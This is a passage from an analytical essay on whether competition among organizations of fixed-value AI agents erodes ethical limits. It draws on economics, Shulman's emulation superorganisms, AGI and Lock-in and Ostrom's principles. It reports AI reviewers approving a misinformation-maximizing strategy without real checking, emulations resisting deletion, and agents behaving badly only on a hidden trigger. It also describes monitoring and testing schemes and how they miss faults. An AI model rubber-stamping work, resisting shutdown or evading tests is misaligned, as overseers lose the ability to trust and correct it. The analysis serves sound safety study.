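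The example also depends on the firms wanting different things. If both wanted to fund the same forests, neither would care which of them won a job, and dropping the limits would only lose them points. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a group with a common goal has no collective action problem in the strict sense, though its members may still struggle to share information or oversee joint work. An economy staffed by copies of one fixed-value agent could come close to this, provided the agent wants things for the world and not for its own firm. Copies that serve owners with opposed interests would face the dilemma again.

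### Survivors that nobody chose

The firms in the game choose the practice they dislike, but the economist Armen Alchian described how a practice can also spread without anybody choosing it. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that firms cannot simply maximize profit, as economists usually assumed, because every action has a range of possible outcomes when the future is uncertain, so nobody can just pick the action that will turn out most profitable. Alchian proposed looking instead at which firms survive. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever their owners intended.

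He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. If somebody moves the gasoline to another road, the traffic moves there too, although no traveler has changed route.

His example about wages is closer to real firms. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a surveyor that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labor relative to capital now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labor. In the Price equation, the whole change is in the selection term. Similarly, a survey of AI firms could find that no agent had ever dropped an ethical limit, even though the share of work done within those limits kept falling.

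Alchian wrote that a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. People often credit him with the stronger claim that surviving firms behave as if they maximized profit. That claim belongs to Milton Friedman, who used it in 1953 to defend the assumption of profit maximization, as the journal introduction *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* explains. The difference matters for step 1 because if every firm keeps a limit, selection has no firms without it to favor, and the limit survives however much a firm could gain by dropping it.

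Imitation can also spread a practice that does no good. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms had in common, because uncertainty makes it hard to tell what caused the success. Some success is also luck. He cites a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. An observer might credit the long-time leaders with skill. *Evolutionary Logics* adds that harmful traits can "hitchhike" alongside useful ones. An AI firm that copied a fast rival's whole template would also copy its omissions, including those that had nothing to do with its speed.

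Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behavior persists and gets copied. If a firm profits without knowing why, it may behave differently next year, and other firms have nothing definite to learn from it. He also thought selection would be weak wherever competition was weak. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), he therefore tried to identify when selection could favor maximizers, according to Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994). With Richard Nelson, he later proposed that a firm's routines, its regular ways of working, play the role that genes play in biology.

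Winter's objection about copying applies less to AI firms, because they can copy their templates exactly without understanding why the templates work. His point about weak competition still applies.

Even when routines are heritable, competition may not favor efficient firms. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) reviews a model by Nelson and Winter in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. Prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, so profit-maximizing firms grow fastest and take over. Blume and Easley found in earlier work that this can fail when prices respond to what firms do. A firm's profitability then depends on which other firms have capital, the process may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

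The worked example made the same simplification, since terse firms grew by 10% a year however common they became. In a real market, the price of terse work might fall as more firms offered it, and customers who needed careful work might pay more as it became scarce. Careful firms could then survive indefinitely as a minority. Careful work could instead become harder to sell as suppliers and customers adapted to terse work.

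Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, whose result Blume and Easley also review, considered a firm whose owners want only dividends. The policy with the highest expected value for these owners is to pay out any earnings above a certain level. Because the firm's reserves never exceed that level, a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The firms most likely to last follow a different policy, so even owners who care only about money may find that the surviving firms are not run as they would have chosen.

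Step 2 is also weaker than it looks, because a firm can lose share without disappearing. Friedman allowed that a failing business could continue if someone outside kept adding resources, and agents who care about a limit could do this for careful firms. *Evolutionary Logics* also cites simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition took a very long time to play out, and weaker strategies often survived because they were established early. The careful firms in the example never shrink in absolute terms, so they become unimportant only if the terse firms keep growing.

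### Competition between whole societies

Assadi applies the argument to civilization as a whole. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count, because the parties chose it. The concept is close to collective drift, but it also includes changes in what the actors value.

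Assadi's main historical case is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from a given area and so supported more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. He thinks most people would have rejected this outcome, but there was no way to put the choice to them.

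The case fits the four steps fairly well, but it is not a clean test, because farmers raised their children as farmers and values presumably changed along with the way of life. Assadi describes two mechanisms for the future. Competition may change what the actors want, which cannot happen if their values are fixed. Or it may settle on a set of practices that stays advantageous indefinitely, especially if technology stops changing, and this can happen even with fixed values.

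Rapid technological change may have protected modern societies from selection. Assadi thinks technology changes so quickly that a practice suited to one level has no time to spread everywhere before the next arrives. He sees plenty of room for choice at present, citing countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels even though this probably slows their growth. AI could weaken or strengthen selection, since it may speed up technological change but would also let organizations multiply much faster.

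Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defense, which would let a group ignore its competitors. If one accepts that competition wins when all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

$$P(\text{no world government}) \times P(\text{no coordination}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage}),$$

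where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Assadi doesn't supply numbers. Someone who chose 70%, 60% and 50% would get 21%, and to get below 1% one would have to be very confident that at least one safeguard will exist. But the calculation depends on its premise. If markets can preserve a careful minority, or selection is too slow to matter, competition may fail to take over even when all three safeguards are missing.

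Bostrom raised a similar worry earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Agents that spend some of their resources on things they enjoy may lose out to agents that spend everything on competing. Assadi cites an extreme case from Bostrom in which digital minds lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them do their jobs. Among agents with fixed values, this could happen only if one type of agent replaced another. In a milder version among organizations, a firm that gives its agents time for anything besides paid work loses customers to a firm that doesn't.

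Bostrom's remedy is a *singleton*, a single decision-maker at the top level that can forbid the practices that competition rewards. Assadi's world government is the most familiar version. He notes that it would make a choice possible without guaranteeing that anyone makes it. It would also have to last, since a government that broke up after a million years would have covered only a tiny part of the time remaining to life on Earth. And it could become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. For fixed-value agents, a permanent singleton would be a form of lock-in, so they would have to get its rules right at the start.

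Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) locates the problem in the production process, which can continue regardless of which agents fill its roles. If one agent refuses a task, the task goes to another. Staffing an organization with identical copies may not prevent this, even though every copy would refuse a task it recognized as objectionable. In a terse firm, the description of a sub-task leaves out the limit, so the copies may not recognize that there is anything to refuse. The firm could also bring in a different kind of agent that would accept the task.

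*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another mechanism, the loss of a check on institutions. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work and participation, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over those roles. AI agents inside an organization have more leverage than the humans they replace, because the organization needs their work, but they lose that leverage once something cheaper can do the work.

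### Agreements that bind

Fixed values should help most at step 3. In the game, the forest firm and the clinic firm both prefer 50 points to 25 and need only a way to hold each other to the better outcome.

If they play every year, a threat may be enough. Suppose the forest firm keeps the limits until the clinic firm drops them, and then drops them permanently. The clinic firm gains 10 points once by cheating and loses 25 in every later year, so it will comply if each year matters to it at least 29% as much as the year before. Patient agents would easily meet that condition. But the threat fails if the clinic firm can cheat without detection, or if the forest firm can't survive a year with only 20 jobs.

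Each firm could also pay a deposit to a third party and lose it if it drops the limits. With a deposit worth more than 10 points, a firm does better to keep the limits if the other firm keeps them. Above 25 points, it does better to keep them whatever the other firm does. Assadi reports that Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for environmental treaties, in which countries would pay large sums into escrow when they sign. The third party must be trustworthy and beyond either side's control.

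Human negotiations often fail for two reasons that Assadi takes from the political scientist James Fearon. The first is private information. If two states agreed on who would probably win a war, they could settle on terms that reflect those odds without fighting, but a state may weaken itself by revealing its strength. The second is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose both states agree that one has a 60% chance of winning, and that state accepts 60% of the disputed resources. Nothing stops it from using the strength it gains to demand the rest.

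Stable, known goals would ease both problems somewhat. A rival would have less to guess about, and no successor with different goals would abandon the treaty. But an agent with fixed goals may still break a promise once breaking it serves those goals. It also can't adopt promise-keeping as a new final goal, as Bostrom's agents might, so unless it had that goal from the start, it must rely on outside enforcement.

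Some futurists expect advanced AIs to solve the problem by showing one another their code, or by jointly building robots that enforce their treaties. Assadi doubts this because AIs that resemble today's learning systems might understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains. Joint engineering also carries the risk that one party will hide a way to cheat. In a 2015 programming contest run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, entrants had to write code that looked harmless but secretly cheated when checking nuclear warheads. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, which would let a country claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

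AI firms face a further difficulty, because knowing a competitor's values is not enough to verify its practices. The forest firm might know that its rival runs an identical model with identical goals, and still not know what is in the rival's templates. Those templates contain the rival's limits and probably its trade secrets.

Agreements can still work without a government. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s capped the number of licenses, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, and the fishers monitored the system themselves. They had two advantages over AI firms. Anyone who took another boat's spot would be easier to see than a line missing from a firm's internal template. The fishers also controlled who could fish. AI firms may find it hard to control entry, because a new competitor can start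 from a copy of an old one's files, and every newcomer that stays out of the agreement gives the members a reason to leave it.

### Selection by agents who can see ahead

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between the companies and militaries that develop AI will favor selfish AIs. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that selection by agents with foresight is more like domestication than natural selection. A farmer who breeds only the gentlest animals gets gentler animals, and people who choose which AIs to keep could get cooperative ones in the same way.

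The reply addresses a claim about AI systems, but it is also relevant to organizations. Agents with fixed values can look ahead, and could decide to copy only templates that include the ethical limits. Step 1 would then fail, because dropping the limits would no longer help a template spread.

Domestication works, however, because the breeder controls which animals reproduce. Among AI firms, that control is spread over customers, investors and many rival firms. A customer who picks the cheapest bid, however carefully, is selecting on price and may never learn what the template left out. Similarly, competition may force a farmer who would rather keep slow-growing, healthy chickens to breed fast-growing ones to stay in business. Foresight turns selection into domestication only if those who have it control what gets copied, and either agree on what they want or are safe from competitors who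 want something else. This brings back the problem of step 3.

### Using a practice now and dropping it later

Instead of refusing an unwanted practice, members could perhaps adopt it while competition is fierce and drop it once they are secure. Christiano's far-sighted agents would compete this way because of what it would let them do later. Assadi raises the same possibility when discussing defensive advantage, the third of his safeguards.

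In the game, the clinic firm keeps its values throughout the competition. If it ever gets all 100 jobs, it will restore the limits, because it scores 100 a year with them and 75 without them. But the forest firm can reason in the same way. The prospect of winning all the jobs makes cheating more attractive than the 10 points in the table alone would make it, so a threat that was enough to sustain an agreement may no longer be enough. If neither firm can eliminate the other, both keep scoring 25 a year while they wait to be secure.

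An organization may also never become secure from competitors. Assadi cites hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans, who could keep their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. He considers whether space might eventually offer the same protection, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. A group that waited for this would have to give up a great deal in the meantime. Ordinary firms face new entrants all the time, and a firm that restores its limits after beating one rival may have to drop them again to compete with the next.

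Some practices also do harm that nobody can undo. If the limits protect people, restoring them doesn't help anyone already hurt. Other practices make it harder for the members to change back. A firm that has left ethical limits out of its sub-tasks for ten years may have no record of what they were, and its customers and suppliers may have built their own systems around the shorter templates. Its agents would still want the limits but might not know that anything was missing.

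The plan works best for a practice that is easy to reverse and does little harm while it lasts, in a contest with a definite end. It also works better if the members write down in advance what they intend to restore, and when.

### Hanson's case for more selection

Selection has so far appeared as a threat, but Robin Hanson thinks that human societies have too little of it and that digital minds might supply more. His *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* concerns norms and status markers that people can't easily vary on their own, because everyone around them has to share them. These improve only when whole cultures succeed or fail. In his view, cultures now change faster from within than they did a few centuries ago, differ less from one another and rarely fail, so harmful norms accumulate. He calls this *cultural drift* and gives falling fertility as an apparent result. He expects falling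 fertility to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation, after a bit more than half a century's worth of progress at past rates.

Digital minds could change this because their numbers could grow faster than their economy. If regulation allowed it, their wages would quickly fall to subsistence. Their cultures could then fail through poverty, disease or war, as human cultures did several centuries ago, and selection between them would be strong again. Hanson is less sure about variety. The transition could let different groups try different things, but cheap communication would push digital minds toward a single world culture. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he puts his hope in capitalism, which he thinks people will accept more readily for AIs than for themselves.

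He sees two ways this could go wrong. People might be so fond of AIs that they protect them from the market, or so afraid of them that they force them to keep human values. Strict control would prevent digital minds from forming their own cultures, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety work.

A reader objected that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean several things. A culture can be good at spreading, an AI can be good at earning money for its owner, and either can be good or bad for the people who live with it. The reader noted that modern capitalism coincides with low birth rates, the problem Hanson wants to solve. Another reader asked why humans should want more adaptive AI cultures, when an obvious adaptation would be to exclude humans.

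Hanson's digital minds take their norms and values from their culture, so they are not fixed-value agents. If agents' values can't change, selection can only correct their practices or replace them with agents of another kind. Correcting practices could still be valuable. A firm might keep an approval step it introduced for a client who left years ago, even though no agent wants it, because none has the authority to remove it. Rivals without the step would grow faster, and the step would become rare even if nobody noticed it. Selection would remove a needed ethical check in the same way if the check slowed the firm down and the harm it prevented would have fallen on others.

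## Whether organizations of AI copies can be designed not to change

Agents who worry that selection will reshape their organization could try to build one that doesn't change. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman described such an organization, which he called a *superorganism*, and expected competition to favor it. Its members are related *emulations*, programs that each reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. They share aims and will sacrifice themselves for those aims, usually by accepting deletion.

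### Why competition might favor workers who accept deletion

An operator who regularly saves an emulation's state can choose the save from when it was working best, start a fresh copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, a copy first learns the material, the operator saves that copy, and new copies of it do the work in short pieces. The method requires emulations that don't mind being deleted, since one that wanted to go on living would try to escape.

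A superorganism could accumulate gains from training by teaching thousands of copies of one worker in different ways, starting the next round from the best performers, and deleting the rest. It could also alter the worker's software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most of these alterations would damage the mind, so the experiments are practical only for a group that can discard its failures. Some of the discoveries would work only on that mind, which would make the group's lead hard for rivals to copy.

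Shulman then considers a market in which copying drives wages down until an emulation earns only enough to rent its computer, as Hanson also expects. Suppose an ordinary emulation produces $1.00 of work an hour and its hardware costs $1.00 an hour. A superorganism that gets $1.20 of work from the same hardware can offer $1.10 for it and still make a profit, and ordinary emulations can no longer afford their computers. A government could forbid this, but an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks, so a country with a ban would soon fall behind one without. A superorganism could even accept a war that destroyed 90% of its members, because it could replace them from saved copies.

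Some people might accept deletion because of what they believe about personal identity. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Fixed-value agents would need neither reason if their final goals didn't include their own survival. Such an agent would lose nothing it cares about if a copy with the same goals replaced it, except any useful things it had learned.

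To keep its aims constant, the superorganism saves one version of a worker and tests it exhaustively, both by placing it in staged situations and by inspecting its software directly. It then runs copies of that version for a limited time and replaces them before experience can change their aims. Any number of copies can therefore share aims that the superorganism has already checked.

But the training rounds also select among the copies' working methods. If the group judges a round by output per hour, a version that has learned to skip a review step can win. That version still passes the loyalty test, because its values still match the group's. Shulman himself expects that, in a close contest, groups would adopt alterations that raise output even at some risk of insanity or changed values. Using agents with fixed values removes the risk to values but doesn't reduce the pressure on working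 methods.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replied that a group whose members share exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. He observed that in biology one brain has more unified values than a family or a species, and that among human organizations a firm has more unified values than a nation, so agreement seems to get harder with size. This objection applies fully to agents with fixed values. Two copies with identical goals can both do the same task, or each leave it to the other, if neither knows what the other is doing.

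Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that an engineer could copy unchanged into every part of a large system. In a real mind, the values may be mixed up with everything else. This objection does not apply to fixed-value agents, because their definition assumes the problem has been solved. It still applies to language models with unchanged weights, because their prompts and notes affect what they try to do.

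He also argued that when the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change independently, and finding the differences could take a lot of work. Fixing the agents' values removes the first problem but not the second. A branch that serves hospitals and a branch that serves advertisers can keep identical goals for a century while accumulating different notes, shortcuts and templates. Somebody still has to find those differences and decide which ones matter.

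Another objection is that keeping only one central version could hinder innovation. If every other copy is short-lived, the organization loses much of what its copies learn, because there may be no way to merge several adapted minds into one. Suppose an organization has three kinds of job. A specialist scores 9 at its own job and 3 at the other two, while a generalist scores 6 at all three. If the organization must use a single version, it will choose the generalist and score 6 on every job, where three specialists would have scored 9.

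Agents with fixed values avoid most of that loss. The superorganism deletes its copies early to keep their goals from changing. Copies whose goals can't change don't need to be deleted early, so they can work for years and specialize. But long-lived specialists develop their own ways of working, which gives selection more variation to act on.

Hanson also thought that making minds more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have already been shaping people to fit into loyal teams for a very long time. In fixed-value agents, that weakness would arise when engineers build them. If fixing an agent's goals makes it slower or less inventive, firms that use agents whose goals can change may grow faster.

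His last objection was that contracts, property and trade could supply most of the gains Shulman described. Before it is copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its upkeep. The copies would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by other groups, and extending those rights inside the group would take little extra effort. The same argument applies to fixed-value agents. However, only the terms written into a contract can be enforced, so a limit that nobody wrote into a sub-task may also be missing from the contract.

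Hanson conceded that workers in one range of jobs would probably all be copies of a single, intensely trained emulation, and would coordinate a little better as a result. He saw no reason to expect the same of a whole civilization. His concession is still enough for selection among organizations, which needs many firms of copies but doesn't need a superorganism that spans the world.

### Safeguards for goals, and what they do for practices

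Shulman returned to the subject in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which argues that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper mostly leaves aside whether such institutions are likely or good.

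They allow that the values of agents in such an institution may change, because an agent has to keep learning to act competently, and learning might shift its goals. They therefore describe an institution that would be more stable than its members. Agents with fixed values would need the institution's mechanisms only if these also protected practices, and some of the mechanisms do this much more than others.

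**Redundant storage.** The institution corrects errors in its goals by majority vote among many stored copies. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error in a given place between checks, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. Storing copies on different continents protects against fires and earthquakes. The same method would protect a firm's templates from accidental damage, but it would protect a bad template equally well. Once somebody has saved a shortcut in the master copy, error correction restores it wherever it goes missing.

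For tasks that need little background, the institution often resets each agent to a state it has already tested. The agent then has less time to stray, and the testers need to consider only short inputs. This protects the agent's goals, but it protects the firm's practices only if the institution also resets shared files, such as templates. Resetting only the agents may even make matters worse, because the new copies don't remember how the firm used to work and can't notice that a limit has disappeared.

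Some jobs need months of accumulated knowledge, so the agents who do them can't start afresh every day. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes having them supervised by agents who have learned less and so have had less chance to change. In research, for example, copies that spend much less time on a topic would have to approve every new design. The paper acknowledges that such supervisors may misjudge many individual actions, and relies on them mainly to stop catastrophic ones. But a gradual change in how a firm divides its work involves no single catastrophic action, and supervisors who are deliberately kept less informed about the work would have trouble noticing it.

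In continual testing, testers simulate important situations and watch what an agent does, ideally without the agent being able to tell the test from real work. Some situations are impractical to simulate. For example, an agent might behave badly only after seeing the factors of a certain enormous number. It could check those factors quickly, but the testers have no feasible way to compute them. The proposal therefore also includes inspecting the agent's internal computations, or supervising it whenever such an input appears. These methods examine one agent at a time. They would also work on a whole firm, but the testers would have to simulate the firm, with its templates, queues and accumulated notes.

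A written goal such as "preserve democracy" will not settle every future case, so an institution made up of AI copies can store one or more minds that understand the goal and wake them when a hard case arises. It can wake several copies, give them the facts in different orders, and let them argue until it is clear whether their answer depends on the order. The stored minds can also judge changes in practice, such as whether a new way of dividing work serves the original goal. But they can do this only if an agent notices that there is something to decide and someone asks them.

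The authors expect practices to vary even where goals stay fixed. They imagine colonies around different stars that keep the same values for ages, develop different procedures for pursuing them, and settle the differences by rules written before they separated. Stopping all technological and social change, one measure in their design, would fix practices too. They are most confident about an institution that lasts millions of years on Earth, partly because it could survive complete stagnation. For fixed-value agents who want something from the world, such as cures for diseases, stagnation may do more harm than the drift it prevents.

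### A missing limit that every agent's test overlooks

One run of an experiment shows the gap between testing agents and testing their organization. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked groups of AI agents to build a program that recommends news articles. The program was supposed to attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5% of its top 50 recommendations. In the test data, false articles tended to get more views.

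In this run, one agent wrote documentation which gave reducing misinformation as a goal. A different agent wrote the code that ranked the articles, and it calculated each article's priority as

$$0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}.$$

With a confidence of 0.8, an article that is almost certainly false (score 0.9) gets a priority of 0.87, and one that is almost certainly sound (score 0.1) gets 0.31. The program therefore put false articles first, and 88% of its top 50 were misinformation. A single agent that did the whole job multiplied each article's expected engagement by $1 - 0.7 \times \text{risk}$, which lowers the rank of false articles. Its share of misinformation was 20%, also well over the limit. Shen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the division of work, since neither agent could see what the other had done, but a coding mistake could produce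 much the same result.

Suppose a firm of fixed-value agents produces this result every time because its rule for dividing work gives the misinformation limit to the agents that score articles and write documentation, but omits it from the ranking sub-task. Suppose also that every agent refuses to promote false news when tested alone.

| Check | Does it find the missing limit? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
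| Compare stored copies of the template | No, they all agree | Storage |
| Test each agent alone | No, they all pass | Simulated cases for every kind of agent |
| Reset the agents | No, new copies get the same sub-task | Lost experience |
| Have several agents do the sub-task and vote | No, they share the omission | The same work several times over |
| Supervise the sub-task and its result | No, the code does what the sub-task asked | Part of a second agent's time |
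| Ask a stored mind | Yes, but nobody has a reason to ask | Little until somebody asks |
| Compare each sub-task with the client's request | Yes, before any work starts | A full reading of each job, and a written list of limits |
| Run the finished program on labeled articles | Yes, 44 of the top 50 are false | Labeled articles, and a decision about what to measure |

Only checks that look at the whole job can find the fault without relying on luck. Adding reviewers inside the process may not help. In another run of the same experiment, one agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximized misinformation. The second agent approved it, although its own ranking method was more balanced. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own.

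The cost of checking whole jobs depends on how rare the fault is. If a template drops a limit in 1% of jobs, a firm that does 10,000 jobs a year has to examine about 300 of them, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. If a full examination costs as much as the job itself, this adds 3% to the firm's costs. A firm that does 500 jobs a year would have to examine 225, which adds 45%. Checking is therefore proportionally much cheaper for large firms, unless small firms that use the same template share the work. A few examinations are enough to find a fault that appears in most jobs, whatever the firm's size. If 60% of jobs lack the limit, examining four gives a 97% chance of catching the fault.

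These figures assume that the examiner immediately recognizes when a limit is missing. A stored mind could do this well if the firm showed it randomly chosen finished jobs along with the original requests, instead of waiting for a dilemma before consulting it. In the news example, it would also need to know which articles were false, because the ranking code can look reasonable to a reader who doesn't work through the formula.

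### Who may change the rules

After finding the fault, the firm has to correct the template, and it needs a rule about who may do so. Human groups have faced this problem for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared groups that share forests, fisheries or irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for generations while others had collapsed. In her chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), she recalls looking for particular rules that the lasting groups had in common and failing to find any. What they shared was more general, and she summarized it in eight principles:

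1. The resource and the people entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
2. What members receive is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch both the resource and its users, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offenses.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
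7. Outside authorities accept the group's right to organize itself.
8. In large systems, small groups operate inside larger ones.

Ostrom started from a definition of a robust institution as one that lasts a long time and changes its working rules according to higher-level rules, which may themselves change slowly. An organization that lasts in this sense controls how its practices change. For fixed-value agents, controlling change is probably a better aim than preventing it, since they will want to improve their methods and only need to stop changes they would reject if they saw them.

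Ostrom's monitoring principle addresses the missing limit, because monitors who watch the forest as well as the woodcutters will notice the trees disappearing even if every woodcutter seems to obey the rules. She cites a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries, which found that people with a recognized right to harvest were more likely to monitor one another, and that forests were in better condition where they did. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work says that monitoring tends to work better when insiders do it.

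Ostrom's monitors are insiders, whereas *AGI and Lock-in* prefers monitors who have been less involved in the work. Ostrom's monitors guard against members who know the rules and are tempted to cheat, and insiders know where to look. The supervisors in *AGI and Lock-in* guard against members whose goals have changed, and an insider's goals might have changed too. The goals of fixed-value agents don't change, which favors insiders. But copies of one model share blind spots, so an insider may overlook what its colleagues overlooked. A firm could use insiders who follow jobs from the client's request to the final result.

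Small penalties for a first offense also make sense for copies that mean well. Ostrom was puzzled at first that many groups begin with a fine too low to make cheating unprofitable, but came to see the fine as a way to let the offender and everyone else know that somebody noticed. An agent that left out a limit by accident needs to learn of the mistake but doesn't need to be punished.

The hardest choice is how many agents must agree to a change. Ostrom notes that groups without official recognition often have to decide unanimously, because an outvoted member can appeal to the authorities. Unanimity is slow and keeps such groups from searching for better rules. In a firm with thousands of branches, it could also block a repair. But if any agent can edit the master template, one branch's shortcut can reach every branch overnight. A firm could let any agent restore a limit but require a stored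 mind's approval to remove one. Limits would then accumulate, including some no longer needed, and slow the firm down unless it reviewed them periodically.

The evidence for Ostrom's principles is respectable but indirect. Michael Cox rated 33 studies on how well they agreed with the principles, and found 24 moderately or highly supportive and one strongly negative. All the studies concern people who depend on a natural resource, which they can usually see and count. An organization of AI agents would have to create something comparable, such as a regular public count of how often finished work respects each limit.

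### One dominant institution or several competing ones

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes that the institution has uncontested military and economic power, like Bostrom's single decision-maker. Such an institution can use slow and expensive methods to check its agents, because it can forbid rivals from using faster, unchecked agents. It can also watch everyone who might threaten it. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, so having an AI watch one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that computing will become much cheaper and the world much richer, and suggests that far less surveillance would probably be enough.

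A dominant institution has no outside rivals, but competition continues inside it. Its departments will still work in different ways, and managers will still copy the methods of departments that finish early. Because the institution controls all the copying, it can select what gets copied, much as a farmer chooses which animals to breed. It can preserve a limit as long as it includes that limit in what it measures. If it measures only speed and loyalty, selection among its own templates can remove the limit even without outside rivals.

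When several institutions have similar strength, every safeguard has to bring enough benefit to justify the resources it uses. Suppose two institutions start equal, and one spends enough on checks to grow by 9.5% a year instead of 10%. After fifty years it still has 44% of their combined size, which its members may find acceptable. After five hundred years it has 9%. No real economy could grow this fast for that long, but the example shows how a burden that is trivial over a lifetime can decide the outcome over the periods that *AGI and Lock-in* considers.

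Competition would probably cut some checks more than others. A test that catches disloyal agents protects the organization that runs it, so an organization under pressure would sooner drop checks on harm to outsiders. It could then end up guarding its members' goals very well but barely monitoring its own practices.

Shulman proposes a way for rival superorganisms to hold each other to an agreement. Each contributes copies to a joint inspection team, which works inside a program whose code everybody can read. Every member can raise an alarm independently. The team may send only public messages that are too short to hide coded information, and its operators regularly return it to a saved state, so the inspectors can't pass secrets to their own superorganisms.

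Shulman was writing about weapons, but the scheme suits firms with secret templates unusually well. A team could read every template a firm uses, report only that, for example, 97% of sub-tasks include the required limits, and then forget the rest. Firms would then have much less reason to refuse inspection. They would still have to trust the computers that run the team and make sure it reads the templates actually in use. They would also need to bring newcomers into the agreement, since a firm outside it would save the cost of inspection as well.

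## How strongly selection has acted on human firms and societies

A burdensome safeguard is justified only if selection is strong enough to gradually eliminate the practice it protects. Nobody has observed a population of AI organizations long enough to measure how strong selection is among them. But human firms have competed for centuries, and researchers have measured how often they disappear, how much the better ones grow, and how closely their offshoots resemble them.

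These counts can indicate how strong selection among human groups has been, but they can't separate it from change in the groups' members. People learn on the job, change their minds, leave, and are replaced, so when a firm behaves differently after ten years, its practices may have changed, or its people, or both.

### Routines and inertia

Nelson and Winter developed their comparison of routines to genes in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). The routines they describe range from running a machine to hiring staff or deciding how much to invest, and are often unwritten. A firm retains a routine by carrying it out, and each employee knows only one part of it and the signals to perform that part. A new plant therefore usually needs people from the old one to reproduce a routine, and even then the copy is imperfect. A rival's copy is less accurate still, because the rival has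 to work out the routine from outside.

An AI firm keeps much more of its routines in files than a human firm does. Nelson and Winter also described routines as truces between employees with conflicting interests, which managers hesitate to disturb. Copies of one agent with the same goals would have fewer such conflicts, so this source of stability would mostly disappear.

In Nelson and Winter's models, an industry changes as firms with poor profits search for better routines and profitable firms reinvest their earnings and grow. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) and *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that the search for better routines matters less than most people assumed. They thought firms usually change too slowly to keep up with their surroundings, so populations of firms change mainly because some kinds fail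 and people found others. Money already spent on equipment and training makes a firm slow to change, as do internal politics. Customers and investors also prefer organizations that perform reliably, and a firm can do that only by reproducing its structure from day to day, so selection itself would favor inertia.

In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They argue that replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider destabilizes a company, and that changing the founders' employment model destabilizes it more.

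AI firms would lack some of these brakes, since they have no staff to retrain, but their customers could still object to a change.

### How quickly firms come and go

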